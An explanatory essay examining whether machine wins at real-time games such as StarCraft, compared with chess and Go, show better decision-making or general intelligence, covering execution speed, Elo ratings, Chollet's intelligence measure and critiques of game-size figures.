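# Real-time games with physical demands as milestones for general intelligence

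## Turn-based and real-time games as tests of machine intelligence

Researchers have tested artificial intelligence on games since the field began. Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and the popular ones have players who have spent their lives mastering them, so even non-specialists can appreciate a machine's result. A result becomes a milestone when people treat it as evidence of progress towards general intelligence, which here means the ability to learn and perform well across many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Up to 2016, the famous milestones came from turn-based games, above all chess and Go, in which players move alternately and nothing changes between moves. Since then, much of the attention has gone to real-time games, which keep running while the players think. The best known is StarCraft, a computer war game. Playing it well takes fast, accurate hands as well as good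 plans, and a program can send commands far faster than a person can, so it is hard to tell from a win alone whether the program planned better or just moved faster.

### What changes when the game does not wait

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. Each side had two hours per game, then three one-minute overtime periods. In the first game Lee thought for more than ten minutes about his answer to the 102nd move, and the board stayed the same while he did. In the original StarCraft, the game continues while a player thinks. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, gives its speed as 24 frames a second, so the situation can change every 42 milliseconds. Ten minutes is 14,400 frames, and a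 typical match lasts about 25 minutes. A StarCraft player who thought for as long as Lee did would probably have lost the match by the time they acted. Even the right action has a different effect if it comes too late, because the situation that called for it has passed.

StarCraft differs from chess and Go in more than its lack of turns. Chess and Go players see the whole board, but StarCraft players see only the ground near their own units and buildings. A "fog of war" covers the rest, so they have to send scouts and guess at what the scouts missed. Both sides also give orders at the same time, and the orders take time to complete, so players are usually responding to actions still in progress rather than to finished moves, as they would in chess.

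StarCraft also gives a player far more possible actions at a time than chess. A chess player moves one piece per turn, or two when castling, while a StarCraft player may own 200 units plus any number of buildings, and a program can give orders to all of them at once. *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* (Buro and Churchill, 2012) describes simultaneous orders to hundreds of units as a single move. The enormous figures quoted for the game's size come largely from the number of ways to combine these orders.

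The last difference is whether a person can carry out the program's moves. In AlphaGo's match against Lee, Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer and strong amateur Go player, read the program's moves off a monitor and placed the stones. Lee said afterwards that Huang's blank face had not affected his game, according to the news report *Korean Go master impressed by Google programmer playing for AI*. This is only Lee's account, but it is plausible because a stone counts the same in Go however quickly or skilfully it is placed. In StarCraft, a helper who read a program's orders off a monitor and clicked them in one by one would act too slowly and lose the match. Programs therefore send their commands directly to the game through a software interface, while human opponents have to be skilled with a mouse and keyboard.

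### A match from the first worker to the last battle

Blizzard Entertainment released StarCraft in 1998 and later a sequel, StarCraft II. Matches in both games follow the same outline. Each player picks one of three races: the Terrans, who are versatile; the Protoss, whose units are expensive and strong; or the Zerg, whose units are cheap, weak and numerous. Each player starts with a main building and a few workers, and first sends the workers to mine minerals and begins training another worker, because minerals, and later a gas called Vespene, pay for everything else.

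From there the player is always choosing what to spend on. More workers and a second base will make him rich in five minutes but leave him nearly defenceless now, while soldiers protect him now but slow his economy. The sequence of his first buildings, called his "build order", strongly affects which army he can have later. An opponent who guesses that he has neglected defence to build his economy can "rush", or attack at once with a small, quickly built army. Players also use all-in tricks called "cheese", such as putting gun emplacements next to an unprepared enemy's base. Because of these threats, players scout their opponents. If both sides survive this stage, they research better weapons, take more of the map and fight over it until one of them loses his army and then his base.

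Players divide the work into macro, the management of economy, production and overall plan, and micro, the control of individual units in combat. According to Ontañón and colleagues, a good macro player usually has the larger army, while a good micro player keeps units alive for longer. Neither skill dominates, and Korzekwa (2019) notes in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that an outnumbered player can often win a fight by handling units better.

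A human player does all of this through a camera that shows one small part of the map at a time, so a player watching a battle elsewhere is not watching their base. Moving the camera takes actions and time. This limit is separate from the fog of war, which hides whatever none of the player's units can see.

The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute, or APM. By Korzekwa's account, a very fast human can average well over 300 for several minutes, with bursts above 600 that last about five seconds. Many of these actions are redundant. In one game Korzekwa examined, the professional player MaNa reached his peak APM in the quiet opening minutes, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, perhaps to warm up his fingers. Effective actions per minute, or EPM, is meant to exclude such redundant commands.

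### Four parts of execution

Execution is the physical part of play, including how quickly and accurately a player carries out decisions. Decision quality is how good the decisions themselves are. Chess and Go test decision quality but very little execution. Dividing execution further is useful because a machine can be ordinary at one part of it and far better than people at another.

Reaction delay is the time between an event in the game and the player's first response. In Dota 2, a real-time team game, players can interrupt an enemy's spell if they act before it takes effect. OpenAI's Dota 2 programs had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, which is nominally comparable to a human's. But *Leveling the Playing Field*, a survey of such contests by Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), includes comments by the AI researcher Mike Cook that the programs interrupted spells in ways that looked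 impossible for people.

Rate is the number of actions a player performs in a given time. Korzekwa found a ten-second stretch in which Serral, then the top StarCraft II player, played at 600 actions per minute, or about a hundred actions in total. Roughly a third of these came from pressing the same key repeatedly to order more of the same units, which is much easier than making separate clicks.

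StarCraft II requires precise clicking. In a battle, players benefit from concentrating fire on the most vulnerable enemy unit, which a human has to find in a moving crowd and click on. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, specified its target by an identifier, so it did not have to aim a mouse.

The need to divide attention is clearest when two fights break out at opposite ends of the map. A human player has to switch between them because the screen shows only one at a time, while a program that receives the whole map at once can fight both simultaneously.

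Decision and execution are separable in practice, though less neatly than the definitions suggest. Weber (2016), in *DeepMind Challenges for StarCraft*, gives kiting as a case where a high APM helps. In kiting, a unit with a long-range weapon shoots, runs out of reach while the weapon reloads, then turns and shoots again. A beginner can understand the idea in a minute, but doing it with a dozen units while the base keeps producing takes years of practice. Whether kiting is a good decision for a human therefore depends on whether they can physically carry it out, so a plan that is right for a machine can be wrong for a person.

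Simple bots could control dozens of units individually, in ways no human can match, for years before any program could beat a highly skilled player. Buro and Churchill describe a 2011 match in which Oriol Vinyals, a former StarCraft professional who later reported publicly on DeepMind's StarCraft project, easily beat Skynet, the winner of that year's main bot competition. Vinyals thought Skynet's macro was good and its micro mostly good, but its strategy was bad. It attacked early into siege tanks that it had no hope of beating, and in the final battle it shot at the medics instead of the tanks. The match shows that a program with superhuman control but poor judgement can lose to an expert, but it does not help with the hard case, a program with both superhuman control and decent judgement.

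### Putting a number on strength

Comparisons between players need a common scale, and most competitive games use some version of the Elo rating, which began in chess. Each player has a number. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the formula for the score he should expect per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect 0.5. A player who is 200 points ahead expects 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, which in a game without draws means winning roughly three games in four. After each game the ratings shift according to how far the result departed from the expectation. StarCraft II's version goes by the name MMR, for matchmaking rating.

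Players' ratings are calculated only from the results of their games. If one player gains 200 points by planning better and an equally rated player gains 200 by clicking faster, they end up with the same rating. A machine's high rating therefore shows that it wins, but not whether it wins because of planning, speed or something else.

### How the milestone moved

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½, having lost to him 4–2 the year before. People had to some extent treated chess as a measure of intelligence itself, and the result started an argument about whether a machine that searched through huge numbers of positions was intelligent at all. Canaan and colleagues quote a magazine article that dismissed Deep Blue's play in the first game as mere calculation but called its win in the second brilliant.

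Go came next, because it has far more positions to search and nobody knew how to write a good rule for judging who is ahead. AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one, and Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* called the win a major milestone, reached a decade earlier than many had predicted. Researchers then wanted a harder game, and Canaan and colleagues date the surge of interest in video games from this point. On 14 March, the day before the last game against Lee, Weber reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was already interested in StarCraft.

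Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, had made the case for such games thirteen years earlier, in a two-page 2003 paper titled *Real-Time Strategy Games: A new AI Research Challenge*. He and his colleague Furtak made the argument at more length in *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*. They observed that the best game programs played slow games with nothing hidden, where a program can outplan humans by enumerating moves. They argued that real-time strategy games would force researchers to work on problems that enumeration does not solve, including planning against a live opponent, deciding under uncertainty, learning an opponent's habits, reasoning about space and time, and cooperating with allies.

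One of their examples comes from Warcraft II, an older real-time strategy game. Strips of forest seal each player into a corner of the map, and a gold mine sits in the middle. Human players soon see that they must cut through the trees at once and claim the mine. The computer player lost because it started chopping only after it had run out of gold, a mistake that faster clicking would not have fixed.

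Buro was plainly interested in decision quality, and the software he built for the research reflects this. His free game platform, ORTS, gave a program complete knowledge of its own units and all visible terrain at all times, without having to switch views, and let it command every unit in every cycle. Buro and Furtak list this "total object control" among the platform's advantages. It is an advantage for research on planning, because researchers can study strategy without working on mouse movements, but it is awkward in a match against people who play through a screen and a mouse.

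For a long time the awkwardness had little practical importance because the programs were weak. Ontañón and colleagues placed the best bots between D and D+ on iCCup, a ranked server for the original StarCraft, with average amateurs between C+ and B and professionals between A− and A+. The best bots were still at D+ when Weber wrote in March 2016. DeepMind and Blizzard announced their StarCraft II project that November, and in December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals.

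### What researchers expected in 2016

Between the Lee match and DeepMind's announcement, the forecasting group AI Impacts and academic colleagues asked machine learning researchers when various milestones would become feasible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports 352 respondents, 24 of whom were asked about a system that beats the best human StarCraft II players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. The clearest wording of the question appears in a later survey in the same series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

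Korzekwa gives 2021 as the year to which the median respondent assigned a 50% chance. The published table has a median of six years from 2016, which is 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) pools the same answers in two other ways and gets mid-2022 and early 2023. These estimates come from 24 people, so a spread of two years is not a concern.

Researchers' median forecast was 12.4 years for a machine to play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes with it, and 17.6 years for one to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. They thus expected a machine to beat the best humans at StarCraft well before one could pick up a new game as quickly as a beginner does. Learning a new game that quickly is closer to general intelligence as defined here, so by these forecasts a StarCraft win would still leave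 a more relevant test to pass.

The survey item restricts what the machine may see, so Korzekwa treated the forecast as still open after the first wins by AlphaStar, which received a list of units and their attributes instead of a picture. But the item doesn't limit how fast the machine may act, so a program that worked from the video and won by issuing thousands of perfect commands a minute would satisfy it. The description that came with the item attributes StarCraft's difficulty to continuous time, a huge action space, hidden enemies and long-term strategy, and doesn't mention the game's physical demands. Anyone who wants to treat a win at such a game as a milestone therefore has to decide whether the demands on execution weaken the win as evidence of intelligence, and whether the larger state space (the set of all positions that can occur in the game) strengthens it.

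## Deciding what a win is meant to show

When a machine beats strong players at StarCraft, people may conclude that it wins more games than its opponents, that it makes better decisions than they do, or that it has brought general intelligence closer. Each conclusion is stronger than the last and needs different evidence, so a reader has to know which one a writer is drawing. Canaan and colleagues reviewed press articles and research papers about such matches and found that writers tend to jump from a result in one game to speculation about machines that beat people at everything.

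To show that a machine wins more often than its opponents, researchers need enough games, under stated rules, against opponents of known strength. Exhibition matches are often too short for this. If two equal players play five games without draws, each has about a 19% chance (6 in 32) of winning at least four. AlphaGo's 4–1 score against Lee was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, and its later win over Ke Jie, another leading Go player, made the evidence much stronger.

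To claim that a machine won through better decisions, researchers need reason to believe that it would still have won with human speed and precision. The final score isn't enough to show this. They can limit the machine's execution to what people can manage, or use the games to show that execution made little difference.

The claim about general intelligence needs evidence from outside the game, such as how much practice the machine had and how well it does in a game it has never played. Canaan and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer human-level intelligence from success in any single game. People make the inference anyway because it works for human champions. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that would also have worked for many other tasks. A chess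 program may have acquired its skill without such an ability.

### The argument against StarCraft, premise by premise

The usual objection to StarCraft as a milestone concerns the claim about decisions. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A win is evidence of better thinking only so far as better decisions caused it.
2. In chess and Go, carrying out a move costs nothing, so execution does not affect the result.
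3. In StarCraft, execution decides games, and machines executed faster than people long before they played well.
4. Therefore anyone who reads a StarCraft win as evidence of better thinking must first correct it for execution.

The premise about causes is nearly true by definition, but people can take it too far. Everything a computer does is some kind of calculation, so a critic who dismisses Deep Blue's chess as mere calculation can dismiss any machine's win. Canaan and colleagues warn that, by this reasoning, no machine could ever count as having mastered a game. The premise is useful only if it is used to discount the physical part of play but not calculation.

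Hand speed doesn't affect the result in chess or Go, but thinking speed does. Deep Blue and AlphaGo both examined future positions during their games. Canaan and colleagues compare this to giving a human player extra boards to try out moves on, which tournament rules forbid. Deep Blue also drew on stored openings and endgames. Its human opponent could get tired or frightened, and Ke Jie said after his own defeat that psychology was possibly the weakest part of human beings. So the human and the machine do not reach their decisions on equal terms, even though those decisions settle the game. A critic who discounts a StarCraft win because the machine thinks quickly therefore has to discount Deep Blue's win as well, but an objection to how quickly the machine clicks applies only to the StarCraft win.

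How often execution decides a StarCraft game has to be measured. Good execution cannot make up for every bad plan, as Skynet's loss to Vinyals showed, but it can decide a game between players whose decisions are about equally good. A machine that has just reached professional level is probably in that position, so correcting for execution matters most at that point.

The conclusion follows from this narrower reading of the premises, but it covers less than people sometimes suppose and doesn't affect the claim about winning. No correction is needed when a machine wins despite slower and clumsier control than its opponent, because its decisions were probably better. Even an uncorrected win is some evidence of progress. Earlier bots also had fast control and lost, so speed alone cannot explain why a later program wins. The later program probably makes better decisions than earlier ones did,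 though its decisions may still be worse than a person's.

### The same rating from different strengths

Suppose, for illustration, that a player's Elo rating is the sum of two parts, one for execution and one for decisions. The numbers below are invented, and each gives the machine's advantage over the same human opponent.

| Machine | Execution | Decisions | Total | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
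| Fast hands, weaker decisions | +300 | −150 | +150 | 0.70 |
| Human hands, better decisions | 0 | +150 | +150 | 0.70 |
| Human hands, weaker decisions | 0 | −150 | −150 | 0.30 |
| Fast hands, very poor decisions | +300 | −900 | −600 | 0.03 |

The machines in the top two rows each win about 70% of their games, because 1 / (1 + 10^(−150/400)) is about 0.70. Their ratings are identical, but only one decides better than the human. If the fast machine had human hands, it would be the machine in the third row and win 30% of its games.

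The bottom row could represent an old bot. The machine in the top row is 750 points better, entirely because it makes better decisions, and this raises the win rate from 3% to 70%. That is progress, but researchers would be wrong to claim that the machine now thinks better than its opponent.

Real advantages do not add so neatly. Some decisions, such as kiting, are good only for a player with the control to carry them out. A program that learned the game with superhuman control would keep making those decisions after being slowed down, so it might lose far more than 300 points. It would probably regain some of them if it could practise under the new limits. How good its decisions are therefore depends on the physical limits it plays under. For a comparison with people, human limits are the natural choice, and the fairest test is of a program that has had time to adapt to them.

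### Whether speed belongs to the skill

Some people who have played StarCraft seriously reject the split between thinking and clicking. A beginner needs seconds to work out what to do next, while a professional needs a fraction of a second because years of practice have made thousands of situations familiar. On this view, being good at StarCraft consists of that quickness. Players switch between their units faster in idle moments than in battle, as MaNa did in his opening minutes, so they are limited by how fast they can decide what to do, not by how fast they can move their fingers. Similarly, someone who loses to a strong program at speed chess doesn't attribute the loss to slow hands. Fast play also involves thought, since players can usually explain a manoeuvre afterwards even if they never put the reason into words at the time.

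Some of what looks like execution is rapid choice, so a correction that removed all of it would also remove some of the decision-making it was meant to isolate. But fast key tapping in idle moments is weaker evidence than it seems that thinking is the bottleneck, because players who could tap faster may not be able to aim a mouse faster in battle. An experiment could test this by giving professionals software that aims for them, so that they only have to choose the target. If thinking is the bottleneck, their results should hardly change.

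Even if the players are entirely right, a machine that thinks faster may not plan better. For example, it could pick the best target ten times a second but never send a scout. The claim about decisions has to distinguish many small, quick choices from a few large, slow ones. StarCraft rewards both, but Buro and Furtak were thinking mainly of the large ones when they proposed such games for research.

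Haomiao Huang goes further and welcomes the machine's advantages. According to Canaan and colleagues, the main criticism of AlphaStar was that it controlled many units at once too efficiently. Huang replied that DeepMind studies StarCraft to develop methods for complex real-world problems, so it is good that the program found a strategy that exploits its strengths. Canaan and colleagues also note that some practical problems require more actions or information than any person could handle. Huang is right if the goal is to get a job done, since then it only matters that the machine wins. But such a win doesn't show whether the machine out-thought its opponent, because the opponent could not have used a strategy that depends on superhuman control.

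Robot soccer suggests a position in between. In RoboCup, where robots play soccer against one another, the body is part of the problem, because a robot that chose perfect passes but could not kick would be useless. Canaan and colleagues describe a proposal by Stone and colleagues for how robots might one day play people under rules that preserve "the essence of the game". The robots would not be allowed to run much faster than a human, and could communicate only through sounds humans can hear. If the robots won under those rules, most people would agree that they had won at soccer rather than a similar game.

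What counts as the essence depends on the game. Canaan and colleagues point out that chess would be unfair if players got better pieces for lifting heavier weights, but weightlifting isn't unfair just because the strongest lifters win. StarCraft lies somewhere between the two. Its professionals train their hands for years, so it would be a different game if it made no demands on execution. It would also be a different game if a player could command every unit on the map at the same instant. The soccer rule, applied to StarCraft, would keep execution in the game and limit the machine's execution to the human range.

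A win under such rules would count as a win at StarCraft, but it might not show that the machine made better decisions. A machine that played at the top of the human range for the whole match and never misclicked would have an edge over any real person, even though it stayed within every individual limit.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

None of this yet bears on general intelligence. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguishes skill, or how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which he equates with how efficiently it acquires new skills. He argues that engineers can produce skill without intelligence by writing their own knowledge into a program, as Deep Blue's did, or by giving it practically unlimited practice. By his account, OpenAI's Dota 2 program trained on 45,000 years of play. His extreme example is a program that stores an enormous number of game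 situations, each with a suitable action, and handles each new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With dense enough samples, it could play any video game well but would have learned almost nothing useful elsewhere.

Chollet turns the idea into a formula. For a single task, and leaving aside how much weight the task deserves, a system's intelligence is the expected value of

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

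Chollet defines the last three quantities using the lengths of computer programs. Let *S* be the shortest program that plays the game to the required standard, *H*(*S*) its length, and *H*(*S* | *X*) the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when given *X* as input.

- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contains before it practises: (*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | system at the start)) / *H*(*S*).
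- **Experience** is the relevant new information that practice supplies. At each step it is *H*(*S* | system now) − *H*(*S* | system now and the new data), and Chollet adds up the steps and divides by *H*(*S*). If a slow learner has to receive the same information several times, it counts several times.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the simplest program that would have done best in training: *H*(*S* | that program and the system at the start) / *H*(*S*). It is zero if the test merely repeats the training.

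Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a game, and both have a generalization difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.4 and the other 2.4, the fraction is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for the quick learner and 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2 for the slow one. By this measure, the quick learner is five times as intelligent, even though both play equally well. These numbers are also invented, and nobody can calculate the true ones for a StarCraft program, because no general procedure finds the length of the shortest program for a task. In practice, researchers would have to compare cruder quantities, such as games played.

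The formula does not include speed of play. Chollet names fast reaction times as an unfair machine advantage that a test of intelligence should exclude. He allows that someone might also consider time, but he means the time a system takes to produce a new skill.

On this account, a StarCraft program that won with exactly human limits on speed and accuracy would still have shown only skill, as would a winning chess program. Chollet recalls that in 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist, listed the abilities that chess involves, among them planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many people expected that a machine would need the same abilities to become champion. Deep Blue won 24 years later by a shortcut that taught researchers little about human thought. The same objection applies to Buro and Furtak's hopes for real-time strategy games, since a person needs to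 plan and read the opponent to win at StarCraft, but a program may not.

By Chollet's measure, a championship in StarCraft or chess isn't evidence of general intelligence until somebody accounts for the knowledge and practice behind it. The objection that StarCraft rewards fast hands therefore gives no reason to rank it below chess as such evidence. Dexterity does matter when a win is meant to show good decision-making, because a StarCraft win then has to be corrected for it, unlike a chess win. Among the forecasts collected in 2016, the one closest to Chollet's measure was for mastering Go with only as much practice as a human gets.

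Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition, and he doesn't present it as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the test Chollet built on his definition, a set of puzzles with small coloured grids, may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Neither criticism shows that winning a single game is a good milestone for general intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence involves more than efficient learning may still want to know whether a champion program needed thousands of years of practice.

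### A test in which speed counts

Chollet leaves speed out, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) argue in *Measuring universal intelligence* that a measure of intelligence should include it. They ask how a very slow agent could be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same result. They add that if time did not matter, a program could qualify as intelligent by trying every possibility in turn, which would make intelligence look easier to build than it is. Against including speed, they note that many hard problems seem to defeat a dull mind however long it has, and that psychologists class intelligence tests as tests of potential rather than speed.

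Their proposal is an "anytime" test, so called because the examiner can stop it at any moment and read off a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The agent faces a series of small artificial environments. In each it chooses actions and receives rewards between −1 and 1, which balance so that random behaviour earns zero on average. The test begins with the simplest environments and a time window of one microsecond. After each environment, the examiner makes two adjustments:

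new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward / 2)

new time window = old time window × 1.5

An agent that does well moves on to harder environments, and one that does badly drops back to easier ones. No environment comes up twice, so memorising the answers doesn't help. The final score is the average reward over all the environments.

A quick agent benefits because it can act while the windows are still short. The first window longer than one second comes in the 36th environment, about three seconds into the test. A one-hour test has time for 52 complete environments. A person who needs a second to act could act in only the last 17 of them, while a program that needs a millisecond could act in 34. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the influence of speed depends on how long the test lasts, and by this arithmetic it shrinks slowly as the test gets longer. An examiner who knows something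 about the agent can start with longer windows.

The test does not reward speed of every kind. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe were concerned that "very fast but dull" agents, which choose only slightly better than at random, would pile up rewards by acting constantly. They therefore average the reward over the number of actions. That creates a loophole, because an agent could act at random until it got lucky and then stop. To close it, they count only the first *n*\* actions, where

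*n*\* = *n* × (time of the last action / length of the window), rounded down

and *n* is the number of actions the agent took. An agent that takes ten actions in the first two seconds of a ten-second window and then rests has only its first two actions counted.

StarCraft has no such safeguard. A player who gains a slight advantage from each of a thousand small commands keeps the total, and may win the match with it. The test also differs from StarCraft because its environments respond immediately and then wait for the agent while the time runs down, as in timed chess. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's approach therefore gives some support to the players who regard quick thinking as part of the skill, but none to counting a high volume of commands as intelligence.

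Speed is also hard to interpret, because it can come from a better method or just from a faster chip. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes to include an agent's resource use in its score and to measure time in hardware-independent units, such as processor instructions. Under that rule, a StarCraft program would not raise its score by moving to a faster computer. The rule works for comparing programs but is hard to extend to people, because nobody knows how to count the equivalent of instructions in a brain.

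None of this is ready for use on a StarCraft champion. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) reports that a prototype of the anytime test did not measure intelligence properly. The principle of testing across many environments doesn't depend on the prototype, though, and applies to chess as much as to StarCraft. A program that plays one game has shown what it can do in one environment, which its makers knew in advance. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) says that people see tasks such as chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as milestones for artificial intelligence, but that these tasks are too specific to measure a machine's intelligence or the field's progress.

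## Reading figures on the size of a game

People who rank StarCraft above Go as a test usually point to its size. Most of their figures come from a 2013 survey by Ontañón and colleagues, which compares games by the number of positions in the state space, the branching factor (the number of actions available at a typical decision) and the length (the number of decisions in a game). Raising the branching factor to the power of the length gives the number of ways a game could unfold, because each decision multiplies the possibilities by the branching factor.

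| Game | Positions | Branching factor | Length | Ways to unfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 10^50 | 35 | 80 | 10^123 |
| Go | 10^170 | 30 to 300 | 150 to 200 | 10^221 to 10^495 |
| StarCraft | 10^1685 | 10^50 to 10^200 | 36,000 | 10^1,800,000 to 10^7,200,000 |

People may leave out the ranges when they repeat these figures. Canaan and colleagues give StarCraft's branching factor as 10^50, the bottom of the survey's range, and Go's as 300, the top of its range. Using the top of both ranges would have made StarCraft's figure 10^150 times larger without changing their argument.

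### How the survey reaches its numbers

To count the possible positions, the survey assumes a map of 128 by 128 squares, so each unit can stand in 16,384 places. With 400 units there are 16,384^400 arrangements. The base-10 logarithm of 16,384 is about 4.2144, and 400 times that is about 1,685.8, so the total is about 10^1685.8, which the survey rounds down to 10^1685.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on what is counted. The survey leaves out each unit's health, energy and current orders, which it notes would make the number larger. It also counts two arrangements as different when the only change is that two identical soldiers have swapped places. If each player owned 200 identical units, counting such arrangements as one would cut the total to about 10^936. The total also assumes 400 units on the map, the top of the survey's range. With 50, the bottom of the range,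 there are about 10^210 arrangements, which is still more than Go has.

Dividing the same ground into squares half as wide gives a 256 by 256 grid with 65,536 possible places for each unit, and 65,536^400 is about 10^1926. The number of positions grows by a factor of 10^241, which is more than the state space of Go, but the game is no harder because the armies, the terrain and the good plans are the same. StarCraft already records where units can walk on a grid four times finer in each direction than the one in the survey's calculation, and using that grid would give about 10^2167.

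The branching factor depends on similar choices. The survey assumes that a player controls 50 to 200 units and that each has about ten sensible actions in any frame, which gives 10^50 to 10^200 combinations. The figure of ten includes movement in only eight directions. The game lets a player order a unit to any square on the map, and counting all those orders would give more than 10^842 combinations for 200 units.

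*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives a far smaller figure for AlphaStar, about 10^26 choices per step. This is the number of possible forms of a single command, which consists of a type of action, any subset of the program's units to carry it out, a target, and a time at which to look at the game again. As a rough illustration, 300 types of action, 65,536 target points, every possible selection from 60 units and five waiting times multiply to about 10^26. The survey's figure is larger because it is based on a player who gives every unit its own order in the same frame. AlphaStar gives orders to one group of units at a time, which is closer to what a person with a mouse does. The gap between 10^26 and 10^200 comes from what counts as one move, so it can't be used to judge whether StarCraft II is easier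 than the original.

Even the smaller number overstates how many meaningfully different choices a player has. Vinyals and colleagues note that distinct actions can lead to similar or identical behaviour. One would expect this when, for example, a soldier can walk to either of two neighbouring points.

The survey's game length of 36,000 is the number of frames in 25 minutes at 24 frames per second. This overstates the number of decisions, because a player leaves most units alone in most frames. AlphaStar observed the game every 370 milliseconds on average, so it would make about 4,000 decisions in 25 minutes. With 10^26 choices at each decision, the game could unfold in about 10^105,000 ways. That number is still enormous, but its exponent is 17 times smaller than that of the lowest figure in the table.

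*On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) objects to measuring games by length, because at many moves only one option is best and the player has nothing to choose. It proposes counting only the moves at which several options are equally good. The criticism is fair, but this count doesn't measure difficulty either, because it excludes the only good move in a chess position even if a champion needs an hour to find it.

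### A game as large as StarCraft that anyone can win

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from a single heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With 400 heaps of up to 16,383 stones, each heap has 16,384 possible sizes, so the game has 16,384^400 positions, the same number as the survey's StarCraft map. If all the heaps start full, the first player has more than six million possible moves.

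*Computational Modelling of Human Cognition in Combinatorial Strategy Games* names Nim as one of the few well-known strategy games with a formal solution. The player to move writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and counts the 1s in each column. If any column has an odd number of 1s, the player can win by shrinking one heap so that every column becomes even. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column is odd, and taking two stones from the heap of 3 makes every column even (001, 100 and 101). The opponent's reply changes a single heap, which makes at least one column odd again, and the player corrects it in the same way until the stones run out. Even with 400 heaps of up to 16,383 stones each, the method needs only 14 columns, so a patient twelve-year-old could play perfectly.

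A game designer's essay, *Solvability In Games*, makes a related point with tic-tac-toe on a 200-by-200 board, which would be extremely hard to solve but which nobody would call a better game of strategy. Even ordinary tic-tac-toe can look enormous, depending on what one counts. Its nine squares allow at most 3^9, or 19,683, arrangements of noughts, crosses and blanks. But in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) put the number of strategies above 10^567, where a strategy is a complete plan that fixes a reply to every situation. That is far more than the number of positions in Go, yet children still learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe every time.

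### What size does establish

A very large state space rules out playing by listing every position. A computer that had examined 10^18 positions a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10^36. Chess has 10^50, which is already far too many to list, so the larger figures for Go and StarCraft add nothing on this point.

The branching factor is more informative because it also limits partial search. A chess program with 35 options per move can look four moves ahead by examining 35^4, or about 1.5 million, lines of play. A StarCraft program with 10^50 options cannot list those for even the next frame, which is 42 milliseconds away. Ontañón and colleagues conclude that the usual search methods need some form of abstraction to work in such games. A player has to consider larger units of action, such as "hold the ramp" or "build a third base", rather than an order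 for each soldier.

They describe three levels at which people and programs can do this. Strategy, which covers everything a player owns, changes roughly every three minutes. Tactics, which cover a group of units, change roughly every 30 seconds, and the control of a single unit changes about once a second. A 25-minute match therefore allows about eight changes of strategy. If a player had ten options at each change, there would be 10^8 sequences, which a laptop could list. The game is still difficult because the player has to know which ten options are worth considering and how well each would turn out.

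A player also has to generalise, because in a game this large almost every position after the opening is new. Generalising is an achievement, but the size of the game doesn't show whether the program or people deserve the credit. In Nim a mathematician supplied the shortcut. AlphaStar got much of its help from human players, and began by imitating 971,000 recorded games. In tests on a single map, a version trained without human data reached a rating of 149, while a version that made full use of the data reached 1,540. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of steps needed to make aircraft worthwhile. So AlphaStar could play well in positions it had never seen, but people had shown it which plans were worth learning.

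### Real time as a series of tiny turns

One argument for the value of StarCraft, made in online discussions of AlphaStar, starts from the premise that a real-time game is just a turn-based game with extremely short turns. Both players move at once, each turn lasts one frame, and doing nothing counts as passing. Described this way, the game has an immense number of moves, and a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle treat it like any other board game.

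Every real player has limited speed, so somebody could always design a game too fast and too large for that player to consider each turn separately. The player would then have to group actions into habits, notice when those habits no longer fit, and switch to others. On this view, a real-time game tests how a player manages its attention. The fog of war adds to the test, because a scout that does no damage may still be essential for finding out whether the player has understood the situation.

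The demand on attention is a better reason to be interested in StarCraft than the figure of 10^1685, because attention matters outside the game. But the game only tests attention if the player is short of time. An ordinary processor completes around 100 million cycles in a 42-millisecond frame, so a simple bot can reconsider every unit in every frame and never has to choose what to ignore. People who value StarCraft as a test of attention therefore have a reason to want limits on a machine's speed besides fairness to the human opponent.

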